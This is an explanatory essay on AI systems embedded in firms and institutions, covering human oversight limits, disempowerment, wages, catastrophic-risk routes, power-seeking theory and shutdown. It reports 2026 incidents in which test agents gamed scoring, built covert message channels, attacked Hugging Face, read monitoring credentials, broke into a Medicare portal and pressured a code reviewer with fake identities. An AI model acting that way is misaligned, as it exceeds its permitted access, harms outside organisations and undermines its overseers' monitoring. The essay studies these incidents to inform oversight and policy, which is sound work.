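Time is often the first limit on human checking. Suppose the workshop's system grows and proposes 240 payments a day, each of which takes four minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 16 hours. An owner with one hour to spare can give each payment 15 seconds, which is enough to notice a strange amount but not to compare an account number with an old contract. Or she can properly check 15 payments picked at random. If 2% of all payments are wrong, she has a 26% chance of finding an error on a given day and a 78% chance over five days. She would learn fairly soon that the system makes mistakes,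 but most of the wrong payments would still go out.

She can also test whether a verifier catches errors. If she secretly adds ten wrong invoices to the queue and the bookkeeper approves seven of them, the approvals offer little protection. This test is better than asking the bookkeeper how carefully she reads, and it also works for an automated reviewer.

A signatory may have plenty of time and still have no real choice. If a company hires someone to sign whatever its AI system drafts and would replace them the first time they refused, their signature satisfies the law and gives creditors a named person, but it doesn't restrain the system. The signatory's position would be stronger if they could refuse without penalty and, like a notary, could lose their licence for signing a fraudulent contract.

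People who do physical work for an AI system can have considerable influence. The clerk who ignored some of Luna's requests could correct the AI manager because he understood the shop. But someone who takes on a single errand for an AI client may not know its purpose, and so may have no reason to refuse it if it is harmful.

People's roles can also change without anyone deciding to change them. At the software company, developers went from writing code to checking it, and in many cases to approving it without comment. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini also worries that companies that automate entry-level work may end up without the experienced people they need to check the results. Lawyers, for example, learn to spot bad contracts partly by drafting mediocre ones for years. Catalini thinks AI could also speed up training by giving beginners a safe place to practise, but a firm has little reason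 to pay for this if a competitor can hire the trainee afterwards.

### Institutions that served people because they needed them

Losing influence in one firm may not matter much if people can still vote, strike and choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these powers would weaken too, even if no AI system ever tried to seize control.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people much of what they want. People bring this about deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But these systems also serve people because they can't run without human participation. A government that wants a strong economy needs educated workers, so it builds schools, and a company that wants sales needs customers who have earned money. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has more influence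 than deliberate action, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, that income would no longer go mainly to workers unless someone redistributed it, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want.

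States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages could end up in a similar position. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and may have relatives in it. Automated forces would remove that limit on the government's power, and better surveillance could let it stop protests before they grew.

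Culture has also depended on humans, so an ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might no longer need healthy human followers to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may correct a failing one, but influence between institutions can just as easily make things worse, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but they rely on the state for that income, and the state no longer depends on them.

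In relative disempowerment, people would live well but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Rentier states are real cases of the mechanism, but it doesn't operate everywhere. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil may do the most damage in countries that find it before they have strong institutions. If so, today's democracies could keep serving citizens whose work they no longer needed, much as they pay pensions to retired people. But pensioners have working relatives, and they can expect younger voters to want pensions one day. Nobody knows how well such commitments would last if almost no one worked.

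Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He considers it unrealistic that a society would slide toward disaster without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly set off sudden political conflict, which he calls a social singularity, before such AI exists.

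This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect any firm or state that holds back to lose out to its competitors. Neither side offers a way to measure whether opposition or competition would be stronger. Timing probably matters a great deal, because the strikes and protests that Jedlička's argument relies on work best while employers and governments still need the people involved. A dockworkers' strike has little effect once machines can unload the ships, so opposition that could change the outcome early on might fail twenty years later.

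### Would owning the machines be enough?

If people lose their importance as workers, they might keep it as owners. Humans currently own all the companies, land and data centres, so they could live on the profits of an AI economy and decide what it produces.

The history of the European aristocracy is a reason to doubt this. Landowners lost most of their relative power in the one or two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began, in many countries without a violent revolution. They had seemed ideally placed to own the industrial economy, because they held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed a lot of capital. But most of the new wealth came from kinds of property that had barely existed before, and much of it went to newcomers. Landowners knew what a field would yield but had little idea what a factory on it would earn, so they couldn't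 set rents that captured the gain.

Today's investors could try to avoid this by buying a share of everything. But an index fund covers established companies, whereas much of the growth in a technological revolution happens in firms that are too new to be in it. Even a small leak adds up. Suppose that total wealth doubles repeatedly, and that each time 10% of the gain on human-owned wealth goes to AI systems that keep and reinvest everything they get. Human wealth then grows by a factor of 1.9 for every doubling of the total, so after n doublings the human share is

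(1.9 / 2)ⁿ = 0.95ⁿ

After ten doublings humans own 60% of everything, and after 14 they own slightly less than half. If the leak is only 1%, their share takes nearly 140 doublings to fall to half. The size of the leak therefore determines whether this problem is urgent or very distant, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

Humans can lose share and still get richer. In the 10% example, they are about 600 times richer after ten doublings than at the start. They could still be in trouble if AI systems used their own wealth to bid for land or energy, or to influence governments.

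People can also own a company without controlling it. Shareholders in a large company rarely know what its managers are doing, and mostly find out when something goes badly wrong. They would have even less control if the managers were AI systems working faster than any owner could follow, in industries no human understood well.

This argument has good replies. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy had full property rights, which AI systems lack. As long as the law treats everything an AI system earns as the property of a person or company, no wealth can legally pass to AI systems, however much they produce. Shareholders also do reasonably well today despite knowing so little, because they can sell their shares, replace the board and sue. They could use other AI systems to audit the managers. If the auditors are honest, owners might know more about their companies than they do now.

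These replies depend on courts and governments continuing to enforce human property rights, so they don't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument that states might stop serving people. AI systems can also control wealth they don't own. If an AI manager reinvests all of a company's profits for thirty years and the owner never intervenes, her legal title has made little difference. But the title still lets her intervene at any time, which is a real advantage as long as she can still replace the manager.

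Most people, however, own very little capital, and even perfectly secure property rights protect people only in proportion to what they own. Someone who lives on wages and rents a flat would depend on taxes and redistribution, or on the generosity of a few very rich owners. Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis often think power is more likely to be concentrated among a few humans than lost by all of them, but that outcome would still be bad for everyone else.

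### Wages once AI can do all the essential work

Even if AI could do everything essential to the economy, people might still earn wages. The economist Pascual Restrepo modelled such an economy in 2025. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) both summarise his model before disputing parts of it. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can do any human task given enough compute. Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless more of that work gets done. Energy production might be a bottleneck, while theatre performance might not be. In the model, AI does all the bottleneck tasks in the long run.

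As long as people are needed for a bottleneck, labour and compute multiply each other's value, and more of one is of limited use without the other. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, they simply add up. In a simplified version, output is

Y = Q + aL

where Q is compute, L is the number of workers and a is the amount of compute it would take to replace one of them. No employer will pay more than the cost of that compute, so a worker earns a. Labour's share of the economy is

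aL / (Q + aL)

If aL and Q are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q then grows to 9,900, they receive 1%. Their pay hasn't fallen, but nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of compute. Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI, while labour's share of income approaches zero. He concludes that "we won't be missed", since the economy would grow just as well without human work.

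Total wages can hold up while many workers lose out. A carpenter whose skill takes a lot of compute to copy would do better than a translator whose skill takes little. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models automation as it moves through tasks of increasing difficulty, and finds that wages rise while labour is scarce compared with capital, then fall sharply once it no longer is. Someone who borrowed near the peak to train for a well-paid job might have trouble repaying the loan even if the average wage never fell below today's level. A stable wage could also buy less housing if data centres drove up the price of land.

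#### Do any bottlenecks stay human?

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes one assumption in Restrepo's model by supposing that an essential physical task takes too much compute to automate. People then keep doing that task for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income even as the economy grows. The change draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, often take far more computation than things they find hard, such as algebra. The slow progress of robots in shops and cafés fits this. But labour's share stays positive indefinitely only if the compute supply stops growing or some essential physical task is impossible to automate, and neither seems likely to hold forever.

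*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that the lasting bottlenecks are verifying work, deciding what to aim for and accepting liability. Accepting liability seems hard to automate under present law, since a court needs someone it can hold responsible. But it may not require many people, because one wealthy insurer can accept liability for thousands of AI systems. If AI can do any human task, as Restrepo assumes, it can also verify work, so people would remain the verifiers only if they had some reason to distrust AI.

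Serôdio expects people to remain useful because of how firms work. Contracts can't cover everything, workers and employers each know things that the other can't verify, and both sides rely on trust. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't solve these problems. But an embedded system can also take open-ended instructions without a detailed contract, and an employer can often inspect its records far more closely than a person's thoughts. The argument shows that firms will still need someone or something they can direct, but it is less convincing as a reason for that to be a human.

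His point about speed is stronger. Factories took about half a century to replace cottage production, and electricity took about forty years to raise productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories. Institutions built around human workers may change slowly too. Software companies can change faster, as the code-review figures suggest, but a hospital can't reorganise itself as easily.

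Finally, customers may want a person even when a machine does the job better. Chess programs have been stronger than the best humans for decades, yet people still watch human tournaments. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini expects "human-made" to become a mark of value and demand to grow for work that depends on status and personal connection. This could support many workers, such as teachers, musicians and carpenters with a loyal clientele. Their jobs could last without being essential to the economy if customers valued the work and could pay for it, so the number of jobs would depend on how much of the income from AI reaches ordinary customers.

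## How connection changes catastrophic risk

A bad order could cost the furniture workshop a few thousand euros. A catastrophe would do far more harm, such as causing many deaths or the lasting failure of a country's payments or power supply. Whether an AI system could cause one depends on its model, but also on what people connect to it and how many copies they run.

### The same weights with a different reach

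Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that one payment instruction in 10,000 contains a wrong account number. In a chat window, this error moves no money. In the workshop's system, the same error can send up to €5,000 to a stranger. If 50,000 firms each let the model make 20 payments a day, about 100 payments a day, worth up to €500,000 in total, go to the wrong account, even though the model's weights and error rate have not changed.

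Roughly, the expected loss is

number of actions × probability that an action is harmful × loss per harmful action

A test of the model alone estimates only the probability, and only for the inputs tested. Connections determine the other two terms and can also change the probability, because a deployed system works from long records, outside messages and half-finished tasks. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, said in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of an ordinary chat. He thinks the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long, difficult task and leaves it unattended.

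Tests can also miss rare failures. If a system completes a thousand test runs without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. It could still fail about 3,000 times in a million decisions.

A system can be safer than its model, too. After its test agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI (2026) claimed in a technical report that the safeguards around its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. If so, the danger came from running the models without those safeguards. But people often connect an agent so that they don't have to supervise every step. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless car, which has no time to consult a human when it has to avoid an accident.

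### What agents did in 2026

On July 8, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. On July 11, roughly 700 of them were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were apparently trying to learn how the test was scored.

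The agents also divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. These findings are somewhat uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

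According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, which many other companies build on.

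Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it but didn't know who was behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI got in touch without realising that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection on July 20.

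Another OpenAI agent had gone unnoticed for much longer. On June 19, while researching medical spending, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and copied non-public data. OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

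The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The figures imply that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it.

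AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Some tasks wrongly looked impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their targets were real. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls what the agents did "genie behavior", after genies who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

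Another incident followed in October, when about 40 agents run by a research company, Trajectory Labs, probed the live website of Epoch AI for answers to maths problems that didn't exist. Trajectory Labs had repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian summary of an English-language report, some agents got back to the real site after the researchers had moved them to a local copy. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

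The agents in the three main incidents had only some of the connections of an embedded system:

| Incident | Memory beyond one run | Money | Tools | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Shared messages, which the agents set up themselves | None reported | Software tools, stolen credentials | None beyond the test task |
| Medicare portal | None reported | None reported | Internet access | None beyond the research task |
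| AISI tests | Accounts and notes left on a public site | None reported | Internet access | None beyond the test task |

None of these agents had lasting funds or institutional authority, so the incidents are mostly evidence about tools. They also show that operators can't rely on withholding a connection, because agents may create it themselves. Neither OpenAI nor AISI had given its agents a shared memory, but the agents improvised one, and at AISI later agents found and used the accounts an earlier agent had left behind.

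### Errors that persist and spread

An error in one system's memory can reach others that read its messages or copy its records. Suppose each system with a false entry passes it to five others, and each of those has a 30% chance of accepting it. Each false entry then produces 1.5 new ones on average, and the tenth round produces about 58 new copies for each original (1.5¹⁰). If recipients check more carefully and accept it only 15% of the time, each entry produces an average of 0.75 new ones, and the error eventually stops spreading.

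Something like this happened before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents told each other that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't built any such check. Hundreds of agents still tried to get around it, and the attack grew out of that work.

This route can cause a catastrophe only if the error affects decisions with serious consequences and systems accept it faster than people correct it. Recording where each entry came from would help, because ten systems that all got a fact from one source would no longer look like ten independent confirmations. Checking important entries against something outside the network, such as by phoning the supplier, would also help.

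### Resources that accumulate

If a self-funding system reinvests its surplus and its money grows by 5% a month, €10,000 becomes about €3.5 million in ten years. This would pose a catastrophic risk only if the business kept growing, its owner left the money in it, and the money could buy something dangerous. The AI-run shops are far from meeting even the first condition.

The account would reach €20,000 after about 14 months, and an owner could interrupt the process by withdrawing everything above that amount. Sellers of dangerous materials or large amounts of computing power could also check who the customer is and what the purchase is for.

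An agent can gain access to more and more systems without making a profit, because each password may open a system that contains more passwords. The agents that read OpenAI's 956 secrets didn't have to pay for them. Credentials that expire quickly and work for only one service do more to prevent this than a spending limit, which has no effect on it.

### Identical copies that fail together

A bank can survive a few bad clerks because they rarely make the same mistake on the same day. Copies of one model might. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI systems that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. About ten fail on average, whether or not the failures are related. But the standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically varies, is

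√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

where N is the number of systems, p is the chance of failure and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With no correlation it is about 3. With a correlation of just 0.1 it is about 32, so a day with 50 or more failures goes from nearly impossible to unremarkable.

The AISI results suggest that copies don't always fail together. Nine runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds and 34 didn't, though all used the same weights. Random token choices and differences in set-up can make copies behave differently. But the Hugging Face attack shows that copies can also persuade each other to join in, so they can fail together without each making the same mistake independently.

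A large failure of this kind requires many copies in important positions and a trigger that reaches them at about the same time, such as a faulty update or a planted message. Operators can reduce the risk by updating a few systems at a time and using different models for decisions that back each other up. Using different models gives less protection if they learned from much the same data or call the same outside service.

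### Institutions that can't afford to stop

A hospital might use an AI system to schedule operations, order medicines and assign staff. At first, the hospital would keep enough experienced planners to take over from the system. After a few years, those planners might have left, and only the system would be able to make sense of its records.

If the system has a fault with probability q, and the fault would cause a loss of H, stopping it is worthwhile when

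qH > S

where S is the cost of stopping. Let H be €1 million. While the planners are still there, stopping costs €10,000, so a 1% suspicion is enough. Once they have gone, it costs €400,000, and the hospital's managers would have to be 40% sure. They can be perfectly sensible and still leave a dangerous system running for longer, because the alternative is cancelled operations.

This becomes a catastrophic risk if many essential institutions depend on similar systems and nobody else can do the work in time. Regular drills without the system would reduce the danger, as would records that people and rival systems can read. But a hospital pays for spare planners every month and may not need them for years, which makes them tempting to cut. Competition adds to the pressure to cut them, much as in the argument about gradual disempowerment.

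### Would a system seek money and power?

These routes don't require a system that seeks power, but one that did would make all of them more dangerous. Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources. More computing power would help a system achieve its goal whether that goal is winning at chess or curing a disease, and the system can't succeed at either if someone switches it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with different goals converge on the same means of achieving them.

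Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets out the argument for AI power-seeking in two steps. First, some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal. Second, many of these systems will seek power, meaning whatever helps with a wide variety of goals, because it would help with most of the goals they might have. Money is the obvious example, and since more of it is usually more useful, a system might not stop at a modest amount.

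#### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and an agent whose actions move it from one state to another. In simplified form, the power of a position s is the average, over many possible reward functions R, of the best result an agent can get from there:

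POWER(s) = average over R of [best value attainable from s]

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of n states is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so shutdown has a power of 0.5 and staying on has a power of 0.9. Each of the ten states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is the best choice for 90% of reward functions.

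The theorems generalise this to cases where one action leaves open every option that another does, or an exact equivalent, plus some extra ones. In these cases, the best policy keeps more options open for most ways of distributing rewards among the states. The theorems assume that the agent knows how its world works and chooses perfectly, and some also require it to care about the distant future almost as much as the present. A 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxes the requirement of perfect choice and covers many other decision procedures whose targets someone can change.

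#### Objections

The most important objection is that developers don't draw goals at random. Even if 90% of possible goals favour staying on, training could produce one of the other 10%, just as most books make sense even though most arrangements of letters are nonsense. The theorems count goals but don't describe how training selects among them. Defenders can reply that nobody knows how to specify a model's goals reliably, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

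The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine random goals in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, and towards keeping one's present desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. He thinks these results only weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

Many goals also have a natural limit. Suppose the workshop's system is 90% sure that a parcel has arrived. A mistake costs €100, and each check costs €2 and removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check is worth €9 and the second only 90 cents, so a system that weighs costs against benefits would stop after one. A system told to be as certain as possible could always use more money for further checks. A small difference in the goal's wording can therefore decide whether the argument applies.

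Bales himself guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts steps in the argument and partly because he expects people to reduce the risk. The 2026 incidents offer limited support for the argument. Agents sought passwords and access without being told to, because these seemed useful for their tasks. But many of those tasks were about hacking, and AISI found no attempt by its agents to break out of their test environment. No report describes an agent that kept collecting resources it had no use for.

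#### What an account and an office add

A system with a bank account can acquire resources through a tool call that its operator expects it to make. In the theorems' terms, money and authority greatly increase the number of states the system can reach, and therefore the advantage of staying switched on.

They can also make power-seeking harder to notice. The agents in July had to break into computers, which can set off alarms. A purchasing system could order more computers and describe them as necessary for its work, and a manager would see an ordinary invoice. On the other hand, a system with an official role has to deal with a budget, an auditor and colleagues who may object, while a hacker does not.

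AI systems could gain a great deal of power without humans losing all of theirs. Bales distinguishes between domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people, incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops. An AI manager that staff can't challenge might dominate them while they remain well paid and free to vote. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

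### Stopping is four separate acts

A chat program stops when someone closes it, but when an embedded system is shut down, someone also has to deal with its money, passwords and official role.

| Act | Who can do it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | The operator or the company that provides the computers | Saved memory, other instances, scheduled payments, orders on their way |
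| Freeze the funds | The bank, the card issuer or a court | The running system, its debts, any wallet whose key it holds |
| Revoke access | Whoever runs each service | Copied data, credentials for other services, accounts nobody knows about |
| Withdraw authority | The principal | Existing contracts, and people who haven't heard the news |

Suppose the workshop's owner discovers on Thursday that her system has been paying a thief. She ends the process, but the bank still sends the payments scheduled for Friday. Freezing the account would stop these payments, but also the staff's wages. If she changes the passwords, the thief's false account number stays in memory, and a restarted system would read it again. Suppliers who haven't heard from her can also keep accepting orders from any instance she has missed, and she may have to pay for those orders.

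AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then had to work with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left there and warn the people the agent had contacted. In the Hugging Face case, many of the attacking agents' runs had ended by July 12, but OpenAI didn't start revoking the affected credentials until July 19. When OpenAI asked for help with the Hugging Face credentials the next day, Hugging Face had already revoked them. Each company could cancel only the access it controlled and knew about.

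The best order for the shutdown steps depends on the danger. Ending the process first prevents new decisions, but it can destroy evidence of what the system was doing if nobody has saved the context. An owner can prepare by keeping a list of the system's accounts, credentials and open commitments, stored outside the system, and by having a second account for paying wages.

### Identification, registration and liability

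Hugging Face could have learned who operated the agents sooner if their traffic had carried the operator's name. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI agents, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could name the operator and an emergency contact. An agent that breaks the rules might leave out its identifier, so its internet provider would have to attach it.

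A registry could link each identifier to the agent's model, spending limit and legally responsible owner. These details are often missing now. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list of 59 incidents compiled by Manifold, a company that sells AI security products. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. But a registry of commercial agents would have missed all three of the main 2026 incidents, because the agents involved were in internal use or being tested.

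METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On November 10, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and standards that would require developers of the most advanced AI to report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports. The review behind the plan recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting and criminal penalties. Legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after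 OpenAI breach*.

A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay in reporting the Medicare break-in by less than half. Of the 83 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email, 54 passed before OpenAI had documented it, and a deadline can't make a company report a break-in it hasn't noticed. Monitoring could shorten the time it takes to notice one. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive told the parliament that the company had since added real-time alarms, and that these allowed it to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours.

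Australia's review also raised the possibility of a new crime, which UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* describes as developing a model that carries out harmful actions, if the developer failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the harm. This would give developers a reason to look for problems before release. But a developer who sells a model can't know every account and password that customers will connect to it. Evgeny Zaretskov, a security executive quoted by ITPro, puts responsibility on the company that chose the system, connected it and decided how much authority to give it. The question of whether the developer or the operator was responsible didn't arise in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, because OpenAI was both.

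### Could ordinary checks be enough?

Institutions have long dealt with people they can't fully trust by capping what one employee can spend, requiring a second signature, separating ordering from paying, and sending in auditors. These controls don't depend on understanding the employee's mind, so they could work for an AI system whose goals are unclear.

The incidents partly support this view. A human reviewer kept the malicious code out of the software project, and another person who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Hugging Face ended the attack on its servers before it knew whose agents were responsible. A human intruder could also have used the flaw in the Medicare portal, so repairing it protects against both people and AI agents. On this view, better passwords and more careful reviewers would do more good than new registries and legal categories, which would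 add paperwork.

AISI agrees that standard good practice stopped the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. As the number of attempts grows, a reviewer is less likely to catch them all. A reviewer who catches 99% of malicious changes has a 90% chance of catching all of ten independent attempts, but less than a 0.1% chance of catching all of 700.

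Banks block a card after a few wrong PINs. The same rule could stop an agent that keeps trying, as long as the institution can tell that the attempts come from the same source. If 700 agents use 700 different accounts, the institution would need to know that they all belong to one operator.

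## Comparison with corporations, employees and older software: is the kind new?

Institutions designed spending caps, second signatures and audits for employees and companies. Stock exchanges have supervised automated traders for decades. The more closely AI systems embedded in institutions resemble these older cases, the more of this experience applies to them.

| | Chatbot session | Trading program | Human employee | Corporation | Embedded system |
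|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The conversation, until it ends | Prices and positions in fixed fields | Their own memory, which leaves with them | Files, accounts and what its staff remember | Stored notes and records, which can outlast the model |
| Funds | None | Its owner's trading account | Their own wages, plus access to the employer's money | Its own assets | An account that a person or company owns |
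| Action | Text for a reader | Orders on an exchange | Almost anything a person can do | Whatever its staff, contractors and machines can do | Tool calls, purchases and requests to people |
| Authority | None | To trade within set limits | What the job includes | Legal powers of its own, which its officers exercise | What its principal delegates |
| General reasoning | Broad but uneven | None beyond its task | Broad | Broad, because its staff supply it | Broad but uneven, because the model supplies it |
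| Copying | Cheap | Cheap | Impossible | Slow, since each branch needs new staff | Cheap, with or without its memory |
| Legal liability | The company that offers it | The firm that runs it | The employee, and often the employer | The corporation, and sometimes its officers | Usually the person or company that runs it |
| Dependence on human minds | A person reads the text and decides what to do | People write the rules and watch the results | The employee is one | Almost every decision passes through one | People handle set-up, legal acts, much physical work and many exceptions |

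### The rows that decide the question

Each entry in the last column closely resembles one in an older column, so no single row makes an embedded system new. Trading programs have long kept records, spent money and acted without a person's approval, and they can do so on a dangerous scale. Hadfield and Koh note that automated trading probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. Such a rule can help because a trading program acts in one place and in one way. A similar rule would be much harder to write for a system that can also send emails, hire a courier or change suppliers.

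General reasoning, copying and dependence on human minds matter more, because only the embedded AI system combines broad reasoning, easy copying and lasting powers. A chatbot has the first two but no lasting powers. A corporation has lasting powers, but it reasons through people, whom it can't copy. To open a second shop, a company has to find a second manager and wait while they learn the job, whereas it could copy an AI manager and its notes overnight.

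This combination could let an organisation add judgment the way it now adds computers. The AI-run shops haven't shown this on any scale, partly because people still handled many of the exceptions.

### Corporations as artificial agents

The best argument against calling these systems a new kind of agent is that people have lived with powerful non-human agents for centuries. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some organisations are agents distinct from their members. David Runciman makes a related argument in *The Handover* (2023), that states and corporations are artificial decision-makers people built long before AI.

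According to *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. Harlow Timber plausibly qualifies, since it has stock records and a sales target, and it buys more oak when the records show it is running out.

List argues that social scientists can't explain what some organisations do without treating them as agents, and that this gives us a provisional reason to think they really are agents. Economists model firms as profit maximisers, for example, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If List is right, "Harlow wants to sell more oak" may be more than shorthand for what its managers want. List thinks a profit-maximising firm fits the economists' picture of a self-interested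 rational agent better than any human does. Pedestrians on a street and workers on strike don't form group agents, because we can explain what they do by looking at the individuals.

A group's view can differ from its members' views, as a voting problem from List and Pettit's work shows. Suppose three partners must decide whether to sue a supplier, and a claim requires both a late delivery and a loss caused by the delay.

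| | Was the delivery late? | Did the delay cause the loss? | Should we sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner's views are consistent, but the majority votes are not, because most partners accept each ground for suing and most reject the lawsuit. The firm can fix this with a rule, such as voting only on the two grounds and accepting whatever follows. Under that rule, it would sue even though two of its three partners think it shouldn't.

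List suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence in which the working parts are people. The economist Brad DeLong goes further in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, counting markets, bureaucracies and professions as "slow AI" because they also process information and coordinate millions of people by impersonal rules.

This is a strong argument because a corporation has memory, money, tools and institutional authority, as an embedded AI system does, plus legal personhood. It can also have goals that none of its staff would choose. The East India Company, which had its own army, is an apparent counterexample to the claim that the first non-human agents with money and authority appeared in the 2020s.

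Lawyers have used the same parallel to argue for holding AI systems responsible. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that an organisation can be responsible for harm even when its members' shares of the blame don't add up to all of it. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, quote the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who thinks it would be unreasonable to accept criminal liability for corporations but reject it for AI systems. However, fines influence a corporation because its people want to keep their jobs, bonuses or reputations. An AI system may have no such people inside it, so corporate liability is a weaker precedent than it seems.

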